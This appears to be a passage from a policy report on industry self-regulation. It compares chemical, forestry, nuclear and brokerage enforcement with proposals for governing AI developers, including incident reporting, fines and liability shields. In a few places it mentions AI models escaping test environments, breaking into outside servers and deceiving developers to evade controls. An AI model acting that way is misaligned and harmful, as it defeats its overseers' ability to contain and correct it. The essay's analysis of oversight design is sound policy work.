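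The ACC's president, Cal Dooley, added that the association did not lobby state legislatures for these companies on flame retardants. Safer States' *The Chemical Industry Can’t Be Straight With Us* quotes legislators from Maine who said they had watched the ACC do so. Safer States is a campaign coalition and the legislators were the companies' political opponents, so their letter doesn't prove a breach. But the ACC described its code narrowly and so avoided judging the companies' conduct. Ten years later, a letter from the ACC's Gann (2022) still listed Albemarle and ICL as members of its flame retardant group.

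### Associations that were stricter

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, adopted its own code in 1991. It suspended several companies for missing the first self-assessment deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their policies to an outside checker. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Nash's comparison of four industries' codes shows roughly how they differed around 2000.

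| Code | Outside checks | Strongest pressure on a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Optional peer review | Disclosure to other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Compulsory audit by a third party | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | None | Peer pressure |

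The codes also attracted different firms. Textile makers could belong to their association without adopting its code, and about a third adopted it, mainly suppliers to brands such as Levi's and The Gap. Chemical distributors adopted theirs because the manufacturers that supplied them wanted proof of safe handling. King and Lenox found that firms in Responsible Care were on average dirtier than the rest of the industry.

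In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that those with explicit sanctions were better at avoiding adverse selection. But with only four programmes, each in a different industry, something other than the threat of expulsion could explain the difference. The textile code also had no real penalty, but its members had a reason to impress their customers.

The forest industry's record is harder to interpret. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported departures from the American Forest & Paper Association within about two years of the code's adoption, but a company that resigned to avoid the code was not expelled. Later cases suggest some reluctance to punish. BuildingGreen's *Groups Challenge Timber Companies Under SFI Rules* reported that in December 2006 environmental groups asked the forestry scheme to act against two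 big participants, Weyerhaeuser and Plum Creek, the latter for breaking forestry laws in Maine.

By 2014 the Forest Stewardship Council, a certifier independent of the industry, had suspended certificates for three forests run by the Canadian company Resolute. Melton (2014), in *Major Canadian Timber Company Loses FSC Certification*, noted that all three had stayed certified under the industry-founded scheme throughout. The two standards differ, so Resolute may not have broken the industry scheme's rules. Even so, a company has much less to fear from losing one certificate if it can keep the other.

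### Why associations hold back

Antitrust law is the most respectable reason for not expelling members. Competitors who jointly punish another competitor may be breaking the law, and Lenox notes that fines are especially likely to worry the authorities. But the risk is easy to exaggerate. The distributors' association removed twelve companies, and the ACC wrote removal into its rules. *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, by Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, argued that rigid or outdated readings of that law should not block well-intended self-regulation. He also warned that the authorities would not accept schemes designed to exclude innovative rivals. An association that expels a company for refusing a safety audit, under published rules and with a fair hearing, is in a much better legal position than one that expels a company for undercutting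 its competitors' prices.

An association that expels a member also loses its dues, and strict rules may drive out others. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also ran Responsible Care, decided in October 2005 to stop implementing it, according to Thomasnet's *American Chemistry Council Renews Agreement with EPA*. The ACC kept the code and grew, and Chemical Week's *ACC Members Upbeat Amid Favorable Industry Conditions* (2007) reported more than 25 new members in the two years after certification became compulsory, including Huntsman and Chevron Phillips. Certification evidently didn't deter these companies, though it probably didn't attract them either, since the industry was doing well and the ACC had won some battles in Congress.

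The largest members are the hardest to punish because they provide much of the association's funding and help run it. In 2007 Dow's chief executive was also chairman of the ACC. SourceWatch, a campaigning wiki, reports that BP, Dow and DuPont accounted for nearly a third of all accidents at ACC members' sites since 1990. That figure isn't adjusted for the companies' size, and an accident isn't necessarily a breach of the code. But if one of them had deserved expulsion, the board would have had to vote against a company whose money and prestige it relied on.

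Finally, an association that expels a member admits that a company carrying its badge was unsafe. The distributors' association dealt with this by refusing to name the companies it had removed. That spares both sides embarrassment but weakens the penalty, because customers and neighbours can't react to an expulsion they never hear about.

### Could it mean that everyone complied?

Von Knebel points out that if a programme expelled no one, it may have lacked effective enforcement, or every member may have complied. Full compliance is possible in principle, since a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. We therefore can't tell a strong scheme from a weak one by its number of expulsions alone.

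Full compliance in the 1990s is not believable, though, because the ACC was contacting members whose progress was slow, and campaigners who telephoned plants found that many broke the promise of openness.

After 2005, auditors gave companies the chance to correct serious gaps before certification, so a company would fail only if it refused to make the changes or couldn't. The distributors' audits worked in a similar way, and in more than 120 verifications their auditor found only three companies that needed a second visit. We should expect few removals from such a system, whether its auditors are strict or lenient. Even if every member were certified, that would mean only that they all had the required procedures.

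### When compliance pays

A simple calculation shows how much an association's threat has to achieve. A company that cares only about money will comply if

cost of compliance ≤ (chance of detection × penalty) + (its share of the harm × harm avoided)

The last term reflects the industry's shared reputation. If a company's compliance makes an accident less likely, the whole industry's expected losses fall, and the company benefits by its own share of that reduction.

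Suppose compliance costs a company $40 million a year. If it doesn't comply, there is a 20 per cent chance that the association will find out and expel it, which would cost it $50 million. The expected penalty is therefore $10 million. Suppose also that its compliance would save the industry $100 million in expected losses. A small company that bears 1 per cent of those losses would save $1 million of them by complying, or $11 million including the avoided penalty. A large company that bears 20 per cent would save $20 million, or $30 million including the penalty. Neither complies, because each would save less than the $40 million it spent, even though the industry as a whole would save $100 million.

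| Threat | Small company's gain from complying | Large company's gain from complying | Who complies at a cost of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% detection, $50 million penalty | $11 million | $30 million | Neither |
| The same, but the association expels only half of those it catches | $6 million | $25 million | Neither |
| 40% detection, $50 million penalty | $21 million | $40 million | The large company, just |
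| 20% detection, $200 million penalty | $41 million | $60 million | Both |

Doubling the detection rate is enough to deter the large company but not nearly enough to deter the small one. If expulsion were the only penalty, the association would have to catch the small company 78 per cent of the time.

The second row shows why a record of never expelling anyone matters. Companies respond to the penalty they expect, and a member that has watched the association forgive every company that fell behind for ten years will expect very little penalty.

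The association can't solve the problem by announcing a $200 million fine, because membership is voluntary and, as Lenox notes, a company can avoid any punishment by leaving. The most an association can take from a member is therefore roughly what membership is worth, and a chemical company outside the ACC can still make and sell chemicals. Lenox contrasts this with the medieval Champagne fairs, where a judiciary appointed by the traders could expel anyone who broke a bargain, and an expelled trader lost his market.

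AI developers are closer to the large company in the example. If six of them shared the industry's losses equally, each would gain about $17 million from its own compliance even without the threat of a penalty, which is still less than $40 million. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which may be far larger than the harm to the industry's reputation. No company will count that harm unless a court or regulator makes it.

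### Finding out about breaches

The Toxics Release Inventory made one kind of detection easier because chemical plants report to it every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The rules for AI developers mostly require reports only after an incident, so they depend on the developer noticing the incident and deciding that it must be reported.

California's transparency act, SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act defines these incidents narrowly, mainly as cases where someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes about, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a test, so the law may well not have covered it. The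 maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not persuade a company to spend $40 million on safety, but it may be enough to get a company to file a report, which costs little to write.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, they must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the root cause and the part the model played. Signatories must also look for incidents they might have missed, for instance in press reports, and give users and outsiders a way to report them. The companies' reports go to the authorities, so researchers can't use them as they used the TRI.

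Developers had volunteered little of this. As of November 2025, the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than Anthropic's second security level provides, and Google said it would "aim" to share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. The institute found no such commitment from the other three.

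The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face break-in, sets out the industry's own view of reporting. The Forum separates voluntary sharing among companies, which should be continuous and candid, from formal reports to a government, which a defined event should trigger. It wants those triggers to be narrow and specific, and it wants developers to help define them. Companies would normally share near misses and other early warnings voluntarily, and sharing information this way should not create a duty to report it to the government.

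There is a good argument for letting companies share near misses with each other without reporting them to regulators. A company that risks a penalty every time it tells its competitors about a near miss will stop telling them, and a government that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. But a model that escapes from a test environment without hurting anyone could easily count as a near miss. If regulators never heard about such cases, they could first learn of a weakness shared by several companies when it caused damage. A regulator could receive near-miss reports in confidence and promise not to punish a company for what it reports promptly.

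Such a promise would also deal with a perverse incentive. Good monitoring turns up more incidents, so a rule that punishes incidents alone rewards companies for not looking. A sensible rule would reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment and for failing to monitor at all.

### Borrowing a regulator's power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO assesses its members' plants but can't close them. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 it had twice chosen to reveal its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can. The agency then inspected for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

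Two disclosures in about twenty years can be enough to make the threat credible, because a shutdown costs an operator far more than losing a membership, and the operator can't avoid it by resigning from INPO. The government decides on the penalty, which also eases the antitrust problem. In the worked example, even the small company would comply to avoid a referral that could cost it $200 million.

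King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, reaches a similar conclusion in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for an effective scheme, and observes that successful schemes rely on pressure from regulators or campaign groups. Direct selling, in which people sell products to friends and neighbours, is a more modest example. ASAE's *How We’re Elevating Trust Through Industry Self-Regulation at BBB National Programs* (2025) reports that in five years the industry's self-regulator had more than 7,000 misleading earnings claims removed and referred 29 cases to the FTC for non-compliance. An executive of the organisation that runs the scheme wrote the article, and we can't tell from the number of referrals what the FTC did with them. But the figures are consistent with most companies complying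 before their cases reach the government.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for the Frontier Model Forum from nuclear power and aviation, and addresses some of its recommendations to national regulators. Applying the INPO model to AI would require an agency with the expertise to judge a referral and the power to act on it. The nuclear regulator already had inspectors and settled powers when it received INPO's assessments. By contrast, when the US government got Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026, the two sides had to negotiate the terms as they went.

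Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes going further by copying FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade, so none can escape its rules by resigning. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business permanently. A firm can appeal to FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. The commission approves FINRA's rules and requires most of FINRA's board to come from outside the industry.

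Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would gain new powers as a self-regulatory body. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer released the model without running them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. The agency would have final authority over rules and penalties, and might be able to sue if the Forum did nothing. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, which matters when models change every few months. Because the system would rest on a statute, the companies could agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law.

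The plan deals with most of the reasons the ACC held back from punishing members. Members couldn't leave, fees would be compulsory and the law would authorise the penalties. It deals less well with powerful members. FINRA has more than 3,000 firms, so it can punish one without much effect on itself, whereas an AI body might have a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. Thomas wants independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The agency's willingness to intervene is the most important, because the companies would find it awkward to vote for a heavy fine on a rival when they might be fined next.

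Thomas admits that financial self-regulation has had serious failures, including Bernie Madoff's fraud. He is probably too relaxed about established companies writing rules that keep out new ones. He argues that compliance costs are no real barrier because models already cost billions to train, but a smaller developer could still lose months waiting for approval under tests designed around its rivals' products. The Standards Authority that three developers are planning follows FINRA's model, but without a statute it would lack compulsory membership and a supervising agency, the two features that make FINRA's penalties hard to escape.

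### Fines, false promises, insurers and customers

The European Union has the largest fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's market access and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. In the worked example, even the small company would then comply if it expected a 2.6 per cent chance of paying the full amount.

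Even that small chance of a fine may not exist. The Commission hasn't yet fined a frontier developer under these powers, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which the 2026 break-ins happened. If they are right, a developer could not be fined for a similar break-in, however large the maximum fine is.

In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that deceives the public, which could include one that advertises a safety measure it doesn't have. This gives voluntary promises some legal force. A company that announced an outside audit and never held one would be an obvious target, but the FTC would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to be prudent. The threat therefore also encourages companies to promise less, or to promise more vaguely. The Canadian executives who balked at signing the first chemical commitment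 were also worried about how a court might use it.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government a severe penalty that it could seldom use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that risk, so the government might have to wait until harm was about to begin. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If Congress overrode California's reporting rules without replacing them, regulators would learn of fewer incidents.

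Insurers can reward compliance without a new law. Von Knebel reports that some gave chemical companies discounts of up to 30 per cent on cover for environmental damage, depending on how fully each company had implemented Responsible Care. Such a discount saves compliant companies money every year, without anyone having to catch a violator. It works only if the insurer can tell who has complied, and at the time companies were still assessing their own compliance.

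Thomas doubts that insurers could do much about an AI catastrophe. Even in nuclear power, the whole pool of private insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so neither insurance nor the threat of lawsuits will make it take the worst outcomes fully into account. Cyber insurers did eventually reduce their customers' losses, mainly by requiring well-known precautions such as prompt software updates. They could do the same for an AI developer's test environments, but it's less clear what precaution they would require against a model that deceives its overseers.

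Large customers were probably the most effective enforcers in the chemical industry. Responsible Care made manufacturers answerable for how distributors handled their chemicals, and Nash reports that a handful of the 16 companies in one study had dropped distributors that fell short. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for inspections of distributors' practices, such as how they unloaded trucks, because they thought checking written procedures was not enough. Ford and General Motors put similar pressure on manufacturers in 1999, when they said their direct suppliers would need ISO 14001 certification. Ford was unconvinced that the ACC's peer reviews were an adequate substitute.

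A lost contract is a clear and immediate penalty that a customer can impose without anyone's permission. A bank or a government department that buys AI services could similarly demand an independent audit before signing. But customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank will want to know whether a model might leak its data, but it may care much less whether the developer's test models are breaking into somebody else's servers.

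### When a certificate means fewer inspections

Governments sometimes reward members of a voluntary scheme with lighter regulation. In June 2004, the Environmental Protection Agency signed an agreement linking Responsible Care with Performance Track, its programme for recognising good environmental performers. The agreement, which EPA's *Performance Track Signs Agreement with ACC & SOCMA* describes as a partnership, came before any ACC member had to be certified. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) lists some of Performance Track's rewards, including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water discharge permits.

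Such rewards can do some good. Innes and Sam cite a model by Maxwell and Decker in which the prospect of less enforcement encourages companies to invest in cleaner equipment. The regulator can then inspect these companies less, because a company that can cut pollution cheaply is likely to obey the law anyway. This works if the regulator can see the investment. If it sees only a certificate that careless companies can also get, it will inspect some careless companies less too.

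In the worked example, both companies complied when the penalty was $200 million and the chance of detection was 20 per cent. If the regulator halves its inspections of certified companies and the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the small company's gain from complying drops from $41 million to $21 million, and it stops complying. Certification would then make the industry less safe, even if the auditors did their work honestly.

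A regulator with limited staff still has to choose where to send them, and a company's record is a better guide than its memberships. In comments to Congress on accident prevention rules, the American Chemistry Council's *ACC House EC Comments Regarding RMP Hearing* points out that 58 of about 1,500 regulated chemical plants had just under half of the industry's reported incidents, and suggests that the agency focus on them. This is reasonable for ordinary accidents, because the figures are public and cover both members and non-members. Stopping inspections at the other plants would be risky, because a plant that stores a large amount of toxic gas may have no reported incidents before a disaster.

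Several proposals for AI offer a similar bargain, with legal protection as the reward. Thomas describes a California bill, SB 813, under which a state commission would license private verifiers, and developers that passed their checks would gain some protection from liability. In a related proposal, developers that joined a certified private body would get a liability shield, and all of them could lose it if one member's lapse led the government to withdraw the body's certification. That would give members a strong reason to watch each other. But both proposals would reduce the threat of lawsuits in exchange for a certificate, even though auditors still have no settled way to tell whether a model is safe.
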